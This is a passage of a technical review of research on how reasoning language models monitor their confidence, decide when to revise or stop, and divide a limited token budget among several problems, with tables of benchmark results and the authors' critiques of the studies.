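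These results limit what Kumaran and colleagues' study shows. The models in that study declined to answer when the prompt advised caution or stated a threshold. The models in Wang and colleagues' study had to work out the threshold from the penalty and then apply it, which they failed to do.

### Ratings and the length of reasoning

Confidence might affect how much a model reasons, as well as whether it declines a problem. Cao and colleagues tested this by sorting each model's 100 problems by its confidence ratings and comparing the length of its reasoning on the lowest 30%, the middle 40% and the highest 30%. Accuracy generally rose with the ratings, but length followed no common pattern across models. Several open models wrote more on problems they rated higher, while the Claude models often wrote less.

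Cao and colleagues conclude that low confidence didn't consistently lead to more reasoning in any model. This fits the open models better than the Claude models, which wrote less on problems they were confident about, as a model that saves effort would. But this pattern doesn't show that the Claude models used their confidence to control how much they wrote, since an easy problem can produce both a high confidence rating and a short solution.

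A rating that a model gives after its answer can't have affected how long the model reasoned, although it may have had a similar estimate while reasoning. A rating given before the attempt could have affected this, but the prompts printed in the paper don't ask the model to reason longer when that rating is low. Reasoning longer wouldn't always make sense either, since a very low rating may correctly indicate that the problem is too hard for the model.

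### A controller outside the model

If models don't use their ratings to manage effort, software can do it for them. Cao and colleagues built what they call a metacognitive harness, an outer program that leaves the model itself unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first rates its chance of solving the problem, then solves it and rates its answer. A small classifier then decides whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. They trained the classifier on the 100 earlier problems, using both ratings and whether each answer was right.

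The model can make up to four attempts. On each new attempt, it sees its earlier answers, their ratings and its stated reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, because that might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a language model picks one based on the reasoning and answers, without seeing the ratings. Cao and colleagues hid the ratings at this stage because the ratings varied little between attempts at the same problem, with a typical spread of 0.048, compared with 0.270 between problems. The ratings could therefore help identify problems that needed more work, but not the best attempt at a given problem.

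They tested the harness on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning:

| Method, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |
| Four attempts, a reward model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
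| Four attempts, a language model aggregates them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |

The harness beat the aggregator by 3.2 points at 55% of the cost, so a larger budget can't explain its advantage. About three fifths of that advantage came from the visual questions, where the harness scored 41.1% and the aggregator 36.5%. On the programming problems, the difference was only 0.9 points.

Besides good allocation, the gain could come from better retries, because the harness also changes what happens in a retry. Its attempts included at least one correct answer on 62.2% of questions, compared with 60.5% for four independent attempts at every question. With a limit of four attempts per question, redistributing independent attempts can't be expected to beat giving every question all four. If the difference is real, the harness must have made the attempts better, perhaps by including the model's earlier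 doubts in the retry.

Cao and colleagues tested the value of the ratings more directly in an ablation on 100 questions from the same benchmarks. The most important comparison was with a version that made the same number of attempts but assigned retries at random.

| Version | Accuracy | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.0% | 1.00 |
| Random retries | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
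| Only the rating after the answer | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| Only the rating before the attempt | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Retries see all the earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 3.09 |
| Four attempts without feedback | 45.0% | 4.00 |

The full harness answered three more questions correctly than a single attempt. Random retries produced 1.7 points of this gain, which is the part due to volume, and using the ratings to place the retries added the other 1.3. The 95% interval for the harness is 37% to 57%, which includes every other result in the table. The interval for random retries is much narrower, at 43% to 48%. A test of 100 questions can't normally be that precise, so this interval probably reflects variation between random placements rather than the choice of questions.

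The sample-size calculation for this comparison showed that 100 questions are far too few to detect a difference of 1.3 points, so it is unclear whether directing the retries improves accuracy at all. There was also little room for improvement, because four attempts at every question would have included a correct answer on only 53 of the 100. The total gain on this sample was 3.0 points, compared with 8.6 on the full set of questions, so the ablation does little to explain the larger gain.

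The ablation provides better evidence that the harness stops at the right time. When it accepted the first answer, that answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the decision was random. Given the average number of attempts, the 76.7% must come from either 23 right answers out of 30 or 33 out of 43. A model that is right 44% of the time would rarely do that well by chance. The ratings therefore helped identify answers that needed no more work, which can save money even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

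On the full benchmarks, the harness helped most on problems with low first ratings, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 55% on problems with middling ratings and fell from 67% to 64% on those with high ratings. But low-rated problems also had the most wrong answers to correct, so random retries might have produced a similar pattern.

The harness doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has metacognitive control. The model does the monitoring, but a classifier trained on known answers determines how to act on it. The harness's designers, like MetaCtrl's, made effort depend on a signal. On its own, the model did not retry when its rating was low, and it had to be told to try a different method.

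### Why declining may be easier than setting effort

The two main studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of control. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the model had to produce one token, declining was one of five listed options, and the prompt said when to choose it. The internal states that carried the model's confidence were available in the same step that produced the choice. For a model to set its own effort, its confidence would have to influence thousands of tokens without instructions to do so. Training may widen the difference, because a reward based only on the final answer does not favor using fewer tokens on problems the model already knows how to solve.

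The studies are also hard to compare directly. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to recall facts without reasoning, while Cao and colleagues gave them problems to work through, where doubts can arise and disappear along the way. Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether confidence also governs decisions to backtrack or check a step. They studied single decisions to answer or decline, but a self-managed loop involves many decisions, and later ones have to take into account the results of earlier ones.

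### Training a model to withhold claims

If models don't weigh the consequences of mistakes by default, developers can try to train them to do so. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025) did this for short biographies and descriptions of historical events, where a model can withhold single claims as well as whole answers.

Their reward gives 1 point for each true claim, takes away λ points for each false one and gives 0 for declining to write anything. To choose λ, a developer sets a target accuracy ρ, at which an answer would score exactly zero:

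λ = ρ / (1 − ρ)

This is Wang and colleagues' threshold formula solved for the penalty, λ. With a target of 80%, λ is 4. A biography with nine true claims and one false one scores 9 − 4 = 5. With seven true and three false, it scores 7 − 12 = −5, so declining would be better. Leaving out the three false claims would be better still, with a score of 7. A reward for average accuracy alone would give a biography with one true claim and no false ones the same score as a biography with twenty true claims and no false ones.

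Piché and colleagues had a model estimate which of its claims were true from its own consistency. The model wrote several versions of a text, split them into separate claims, and rated how well each claim agreed with the other versions. It then wrote new versions based on the claims it rated as likely. The researchers scored every version by its expected reward, added a refusal with a score of 0, and trained the model to prefer the best option to the worst. After training, the model wrote its answer in one pass, with no extra computation for checking.

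Piché and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two small models from 2023 that are now long outdated. After training, both made fewer false claims about well-known and obscure subjects. The trained Llama model hadn't simply learned to say less, because it made more claims than a cautiously prompted Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, and was at least as accurate. Training with a higher accuracy target produced models that made fewer claims and got more of them right. However, they note in a 2024 preprint of the paper that Llama 2 was poorly calibrated for targets above 70%.

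This is good evidence that training can produce restraint, but weaker evidence that the trained model monitors itself while it writes. The self-assessment took place when Piché and colleagues were building the training data. The trained model could get much of the same benefit by learning to write less about obscure people, regardless of what it knows about each one. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing people who are equally obscure but whom the model knows to different degrees.

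## Stopping and revising within one problem

A model working through a problem must repeatedly decide whether to continue. It can stop too early, or write for pages after it has a sound answer. A reader can't tell which is happening from the model's remarks about checking. In the counting example, the first check made the model change its answer from 47 to 41. The second check didn't change the answer, but it would have if the corrected formula had failed too. If the model had then recalculated 33 plus 20 minus 12 several more times, it would have been writing after the answer was settled, because no likely result would have changed it.

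All three passages could begin with "Wait, let me check". A reader can see in the trace whether the model changed its answer, but not whether a check that confirmed the answer could have led the model to change it, because that depends on what the model would have done with a different result. Researchers investigate this by cutting traces short, altering them, or reading the model's internal states.

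### Second thoughts after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted corrections and confirmations in the traces of eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The largest was DeepSeek-R1-0528, and newer models now outperform all eight. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems, and another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of these marks in a sample of 100 traces. Kang and colleagues call the text between one possible final answer and the next a reflection.

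More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a model that managed its effort well would do the reverse.

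These counts leave out any revision a model makes before its first complete answer. If it drops a bad approach or catches a wrong sign halfway through a derivation, Kang and colleagues count that as ordinary forward reasoning. Their results therefore show that models rarely reverse a complete answer, but not that they rarely correct themselves.

Training on long traces helps even though reflections fix so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut traces at each of the first six candidate answers and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on an equal number of tokens from each version. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Varying the share of training traces with a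 real correction, from none to all, had no clear effect on accuracy or on how often the models fixed their mistakes.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The training evidently taught these models to solve problems better and to write reflections, but did little to teach them to correct a finished answer. The results also count against the idea that length alone explains the gains, since thousands of extra tokens after the first answer added almost nothing.

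### "Aha!" moments

Some changes of mind come earlier, when a model abandons its approach midway and tries another. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to such "Aha!" moments in 2025. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether they help, using a definition that compares checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. A problem has an "Aha!" moment at a given checkpoint if:

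1. all earlier checkpoints almost always failed the problem;
2. their traces rarely changed strategy midway; and
3. at this checkpoint, traces that change strategy are right more often than traces in general.

Suppose a model has failed a problem at every checkpoint so far without changing strategy. At the next checkpoint, it solves the problem in two of eight traces. If four of the eight traces change strategy, including both correct ones, then accuracy is 50% among those four and 25% among all eight, so the problem qualifies. The third condition is easy to meet by luck, because a single correct trace is enough if it is the only one that changes strategy.

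d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, all small and now outdated, with reinforcement learning. They collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle with sliding blocks, and used GPT-4o to identify changes of strategy. Such changes occurred in 6.31% of traces, and only 1.79% of samples met the full definition of an "Aha!" moment.

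The smallest model's accuracy was 2.57% on traces with a change of strategy and 16.44% on those without, but this comparison is misleading because it pools three kinds of problem. The paper's figures imply that about 83% of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Adjusting for the problem attempted in each trace reduces that gap from 18 points to about 8.

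Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing strategy lowers accuracy. A model is more likely to change strategy when its first approach is failing, so traces with a change would tend to be less accurate even if every change made a correct answer more likely. The evidence does show that spontaneous changes are too rare to explain much of the models' accuracy.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran every problem a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. The improvement was larger where the model had been most uncertain about its next tokens. But each second pass costs another full generation, and the comparison is with the first pass alone rather than with another use of the same tokens. As in budget forcing, the software made the decision to reconsider.

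Newer models are better at revising their answers, at least on some tasks. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in a picture. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. For all eleven, the final answer was right more often than the first answer in the trace, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%.

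Individual models also failed to keep 7.7% to 60.2% of the better interpretations they came across. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where a model noted a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no useful revision. Those traces fit Nelson and Narens's description of a "spylike" mechanism, which has information but no power. However, Guo and colleagues could analyse only the visible text, which averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have missed much of the reasoning.

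An experiment with two Qwen models suggests that revisions can fail because the model's earlier reasoning makes it more likely to keep a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues took traces in which the model had identified a conflict with its wrong answer, and let it continue with either its earlier reasoning or only a summary of the evidence and the conflict. With the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 56.7% of 60 cases. With only the summary, it did so in 25.0%, and it found the right answer in 18.3% of cases, up from 10.0%. But removing the earlier reasoning also led to more errors on problems where the model's answer had been right.

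### Dating the moment of commitment

A model may reach its final answer well before writing it. Forced answering can help find when this happens. Software cuts off the reasoning trace at some point, closes it and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points shows when the forced answer begins to match the final one. Another method, which takes less compute, is to train a probe to predict the final answer from the internal states the model has produced so far.

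Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, and a probe shows how predictable the final answer is. Both are slightly different from commitment. If a model ends up with the answer it favoured at the start in nine cases out of ten, a good probe will be 90% confident in that answer from the first token, even though the reasoning changes the answer in the tenth case.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied both methods to DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS 120B, which newer models have surpassed. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report whether the text had indicated a final answer. On MMLU-Redux, which has broad multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions,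 all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over a trace. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the internal states did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker.

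Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the text reads like deliberation although the model is already confident in an answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed high. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the model first favoured the answer for Python 2. Partway through the trace, it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

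"Performative" may suggest an intention to put on a show, but training that rewards only the final answer is a simpler explanation.

At least some of the second thoughts were genuine. In DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. They were therefore more common when the model was less certain. The timing doesn't establish what caused this correlation. Depending on the model and the benchmark, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, to precede them, or to show no clear relation to them.

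In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. All three models are much weaker than today's best. They found that a model's confidence in its answer usually jumps at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in a reasoning trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

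Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more wrong answers with some confidence and then dropped them. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. So the model does revise its answers, mostly in the part of the trace that Kang and colleagues' count of reflections can leave out. After the boundary, the model still often hedged and rechecked, but its forced answer hardly changed.

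Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace, which are likely to produce the most performative reasoning.

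They also tested what each part of the trace contributes by randomly changing some of its numbers. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer on AIME 2025.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did more damage, but that condition was also harder. The software deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged reasoning to work from, whereas in the other condition it could still see its intact derivation.

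The 72% figure means that errors in the supposedly idle part of the trace changed the answer in the other 28% of runs. In some of these runs, the model may have just copied a damaged restatement of its answer. Still, the later text can influence the answer, so a mistaken check there might change it too, though such checks rarely go wrong under normal conditions.

### When a confirming check is worth its cost

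A defender of long traces can object that a check shouldn't be judged by how often it changes the answer. If most answers are right, even an excellent check will mostly confirm them.

Checking can improve a model's accuracy even when most checks confirm the first answer. Suppose a model's first answers are right on 900 of 1,000 problems. It then checks every answer, never rejects a right one, and fixes half of the wrong ones. It confirms 950 answers (95%) and corrects 50, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 95%.

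A check can also be valuable when it leaves the answer unchanged. Of the 950 confirmed answers, 900 (94.7%) are right, compared with 90% of answers before the check. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 12, and the model may decline to answer for 0 points. It should then answer only if it is at least 92.3% confident (12/13). Without the check, it should decline every question and score 0. With the check, it can answer them all and score 950 − 50 × 12 = 350. The confirmed answers contribute 300 of those points because the check raises confidence in them above the threshold.

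The objection is sound in principle, but it depends on the check being good at finding errors. In Kang and colleagues' training experiments, when one candidate answer was wrong, the next was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. A check that fixed 5% of errors would correct 5 of the 100 wrong answers in the example and confirm the other 995 answers, including 95 wrong ones. Only 90.5% of the confirmed answers would be right, which is still too low to risk the penalty. The 4% to 6% figures come from small models on difficult mathematics, so they may understate what a stronger model's checks can do.

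Real checks also spoil some right answers. If a is the accuracy of first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

For Qwen 3.8 Max on the rebus puzzles, this gives 0.5 × 0.228 − 0.5 × 0.059, or 8.4 points. With the same r and d, revision would lower accuracy by 3 points if 90% of first answers were right, and would have no net effect at 79%. Both r and d would probably be different on easier problems, but the formula shows why a model should revise only answers that are likely to be wrong. The models Kang and colleagues tested did the opposite by reflecting more on easy problems.

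Checking is even less useful when repeated. The 100 human-reviewed traces contained 426 candidate answers, or about three reflections per trace after the first answer. In the worked example, a second check would fix 25 of the 50 remaining errors if it were independent of the first, but none if it used the same method and had the same blind spots, even though it would take as much computation.

### What early exit saves and costs

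Stopping a model as soon as it has an answer directly tests whether the rest of the trace matters. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens. The removed text was mostly confirmation, but without it average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 5.8 points.

They then added a classifier that reads only the question and predicts whether reflection will help. If so, the model may continue to its third candidate answer. With the classifier, the system saved 24.5% of tokens and lost 2.9 points.

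A random rule would have done nearly as well. Stopping at the first answer on a randomly chosen 82% of problems would also save 24.5% of tokens, and would lose about 3.1 points (82% of 3.8). The classifier therefore did only about 0.2 points better than random selection, a difference that could easily be chance.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe became confident enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a confidence threshold of 95% saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, answers forced at the start of the trace were already quite accurate, so a rule that always stops after a few sentences might also have done well, but the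 main results don't include such a rule.

Scalena and colleagues compared a fixed rule, which cut every trace at the same percentage of its length, with a probe that predicts from internal states whether the model has reached its final answer. On MATH-500, fixed cuts lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. Stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe beat the fixed rule at every level of savings, which is good evidence that the right stopping point varies from trace to trace and that the internal states help locate it.

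The probe worked less well on some other tasks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and reduced token use by only 6%. Its success on mathematics still suggests that gpt-oss-20b writes more than necessary, since the model kept writing even though its internal states contained information about when to stop.

### Controllers that stop or redirect reasoning

Developers can build a controller to act on such information, or train the model to do so. The systems below differ in what they control and which signal they use. The last column shows whether the main results include a simpler stopping rule.

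| System | What it controls | Signal | Fixed or random stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' early stopping | Stops at the first or third answer | Candidate answers in the text, and the question | Always stops at the first answer, with fewer tokens |
| Boppana and colleagues' probe | Stops | Internal states | None |
| Scalena and colleagues' probe | Stops | Internal states | Cuts at a fixed share of the trace, at various savings |
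| MetaCtrl | Continues, shortens, skips ahead or stops | Another model's reading of the trace | None with equal tokens |
| MERA | Continues, backtracks or stops | Remarks the model writes about its reasoning | Length limits learned in training, but no random rule |

Unlike all of these, Meta-R1's step limit is set by a second model before the reasoning starts. The limit therefore can't depend on whether the reasoning model has found an answer, is still stuck, or has gone wrong.

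The timing of the controller's decisions matters in MetaCtrl. When Wen and colleagues consulted the controller every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 86.0%, and its traces became 27.3% longer than with no controller. Consulting it at transition words made the traces 65% shorter but lowered accuracy to 71.2%. Neither variant is a fair test of stopping, because they used different numbers of tokens and the controller still chose the actions. Shuffling MetaCtrl's interventions among problems would be a fairer test.

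Giving the controller a fifth action, which asked the reasoning model to check its work, lowered accuracy and token savings on all five benchmarks. This fits the evidence that extra checks find few errors.

Of the methods compared with MetaCtrl, DEER is the closest to a simple stopping rule. It stops a model once the model is confident enough in a trial answer. With Qwen3-8B, DEER averaged 68.0% on four benchmarks and used 32.4% fewer tokens, while MetaCtrl averaged 70.5% and used 50.0% fewer. Without either system, the model scored 67.0%. MetaCtrl's advantage over DEER can't come from longer traces, but it might come from the instructions to be concise rather than from when MetaCtrl gives them.

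MERA comes closest to a self-managed loop, because one model both reasons and makes the decisions. In *From “Aha Moments” to Controllable Thinking*, Ha, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models to alternate between reasoning sections and short control sections, in which the model assesses its work so far and decides whether to continue, backtrack or stop. To make the training data, they found places where a reasoning model had written words such as "wait", used Llama-3.3-70B to write a control remark there, and then had the reasoning model continue from that remark.

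After supervised fine-tuning, Ha and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the control sections. The reward was higher if a remark followed the required format and resembled the one Llama had written, as judged by GPT-4o. It did not depend on whether the decision led to a correct answer or saved tokens. The models therefore learned to imitate Llama's judgement of their reasoning. That judgement could be wrong if different things are difficult for them than for Llama.

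The method still raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 71.2% to 76.0%, while reducing its average output from 7,488 to 4,680 tokens. A competing method that trains the model to keep to a length limit scored 66.4% with 5,632 tokens, and one that suppresses words such as "wait" scored 66.1% with 6,333. Ha and colleagues found similar gains in versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. All three models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones.

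Since MERA used fewer tokens than either competitor, longer output can't explain its higher accuracy. But the training could have improved the reasoning itself, as it may have done in SR²AM, without teaching the model when to stop. A test would be to keep the trained model but replace its control remarks with remarks of the same length from other problems. If the original remarks guide the reasoning, this change should make the model stop at worse moments and solve fewer problems.

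## Dividing a limited budget among several problems

When a model works on a single problem, the tokens it saves by stopping early have no other use. In an exam with one token budget for all the questions, it can use them on other questions. Researchers calculating the value of computation otherwise have to choose a penalty for each reasoning step, but with a shared budget the penalty is whatever the same tokens could have added to the score on other questions. This makes a shared budget a better test of whether a model controls its reasoning. A model may write at length about a hard problem just because the solution is long, but to do well in such an exam it has to abandon some questions that it could have continued working on.

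### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. If question i is worth vᵢ points and takes wᵢ tokens to solve, and the budget is B, the task is to

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ B

where xᵢ is 1 if the model attempts the question and 0 if it skips it. Suppose an exam has three questions and a budget of 10,000 tokens:

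| Question | Points | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 5,000 |

A model that takes the questions in order solves the first, runs out of tokens on the second and scores 10. A model that skips the first question solves the other two and scores 13. Dividing the budget equally gives each question 3,333 tokens, too few to solve any of them.

The best choice depends on the points and the budget. If the first question were worth 15 points, the model should spend its tokens on that one. With a budget of 14,000 tokens, it should answer the first and third for 17 points and skip the second, even though the second is worth the most points per token.

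A model also has to estimate the costs, and its estimates may be wrong. Suppose it starts with the second question and finds after 3,000 tokens that it needs 5,000 more. It has 7,000 left, enough to finish this question for 6 points or solve the third for 7. The 3,000 tokens are gone in either case, so it should switch. A more realistic formulation therefore lets the model choose an amount bᵢ for each question, which gives it a probability pᵢ(bᵢ) of success:

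maximise Σ vᵢpᵢ(bᵢ), subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ B

### Exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions

Fan and colleagues built 50 exams at each of three lengths from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They tested two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, three Qwen3 models, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Newer models have surpassed all of these. The models saw every question and its point value at once and could work in any order. The prompt stated the total budget but gave no running count of the tokens used, so a model could misjudge how much it had left.

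The researchers split each trace at markers such as "Q3" and assigned the text after each marker to that question. This is approximate, since a model can return to a question without naming it. They then measured how closely the number of tokens used on each question followed three properties of the questions. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, averaged over the seven models.

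| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

For position and difficulty, they used randomly ordered exams with equal points and calculated partial correlations, which adjust for chance links between the two:

ρ(effort, position | difficulty) = (ρₑₚ − ρₑᵈρₚᵈ) / √((1 − ρₑᵈ²)(1 − ρₚᵈ²))

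The subscripts e, p and d stand for effort, position and difficulty. Suppose the correlation between effort and position (ρₑₚ) is −0.25. If hard questions tend to come early (ρₚᵈ = −0.3) and take more effort (ρₑᵈ = 0.3), the correlation adjusted for difficulty is −0.18. Point values were assigned at random.

The position result is the strongest evidence that the models allocate poorly, because a good allocator has no reason to favour early questions in a randomly ordered exam. The weak link with point value also suggests poor allocation. The falling correlation with difficulty is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues take it to mean that models don't plan to work longer on hard questions, and do so only once they have started them. But the total budget stayed the same as the exams grew, so a 20-question exam allowed a quarter as many tokens per question as a 5-question one. With so many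 fewer tokens per question, a good allocator would skip many hard questions, which would also weaken the correlation.

Coverage, the share of questions that received substantial work, is ambiguous in the same way. In the five open models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves, it fell from 80% to 40% as the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions. But the number of questions covered doubled, from 4.0 to 8.1, and no allocator could have worked on all 20 questions as thoroughly as on 5.

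A better test is whether the models chose the right questions. Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided each question's points by the tokens used, counting failed questions as zero. In 10-question exams with random points, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the best ones by this measure 59% of the time, the same as chance, and with the earliest ones 76% of the time. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large budget. One attempt per question gives only a rough estimate of how many tokens it needs and whether the model can solve it, but a model that chose well should still have beaten chance.

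The models did respond somewhat to points, however. When hard questions came first and were worth the most, the order in which Qwen3-32B worked had a correlation of 0.55 with the order on the page. When the hard questions still came first but were worth the least, the correlation was −0.25, so the model tended to leave them until later. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell from 0.82 to 0.34. These models may respond to points when the easy questions are also worth the most, which makes the choice obvious. The DeepSeek-V4 models adapted less. When easy questions were worth the most, these models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hard questions first than with them last.

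Fan and colleagues also told the models that questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan how to use their budget. In 20-question exams, this raised the open models' coverage from 40% to 54%, but they still worked through the questions in nearly the order printed on the page (0.60, compared with 0.64 without the instruction). The correlation between the effort they put into a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction made the models spread their effort more widely without directing it to more valuable questions. Fan and colleagues don't report whether it raised scores.

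For comparison, the models also solved each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the budget. They scored 2.6 points higher when 5 questions shared the budget than when it was split equally, but 0.4 points lower with 10 questions and 5.0 points lower with 20, where all seven models scored lower. Both setups had the same total token budget, but separate prompts also keep the model from confusing one question with another.

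### Contests and the hindsight oracle

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. They gave the models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget shared across the six. In the tool-free setting, the budget limited output tokens. In the agentic setting, it limited actions such as running code, and the model could see how many remained. They set the budget at 20% or 80% of what each model used on such contests without a limit.

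They compared the results with an oracle, a calculation of the best way to divide the budget. To build it, they ran every problem separately five times at each of five budget levels and recorded the success rates. For each contest, they then tried all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of the five levels or nothing and, of those within the budget, kept the one with the most expected successes. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six at the 80% budget, across the three subjects.

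| Model | Tool-free contest | Tool-free oracle | Agentic contest | Agentic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.30 | 4.78 | 4.23 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.86 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 4.09 | 5.07 |
| Hy-3 | 3.28 | 4.24 | 1.25 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.23 | 2.89 | 4.64 | 5.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.13 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 5.15 |

Across both budgets, both settings and all three subjects, the oracle was ahead in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. But the oracle starts with each problem's success rates, whereas a real allocator has to use part of its budget to find out which problems it can solve, so even an ideal allocator would trail the oracle.

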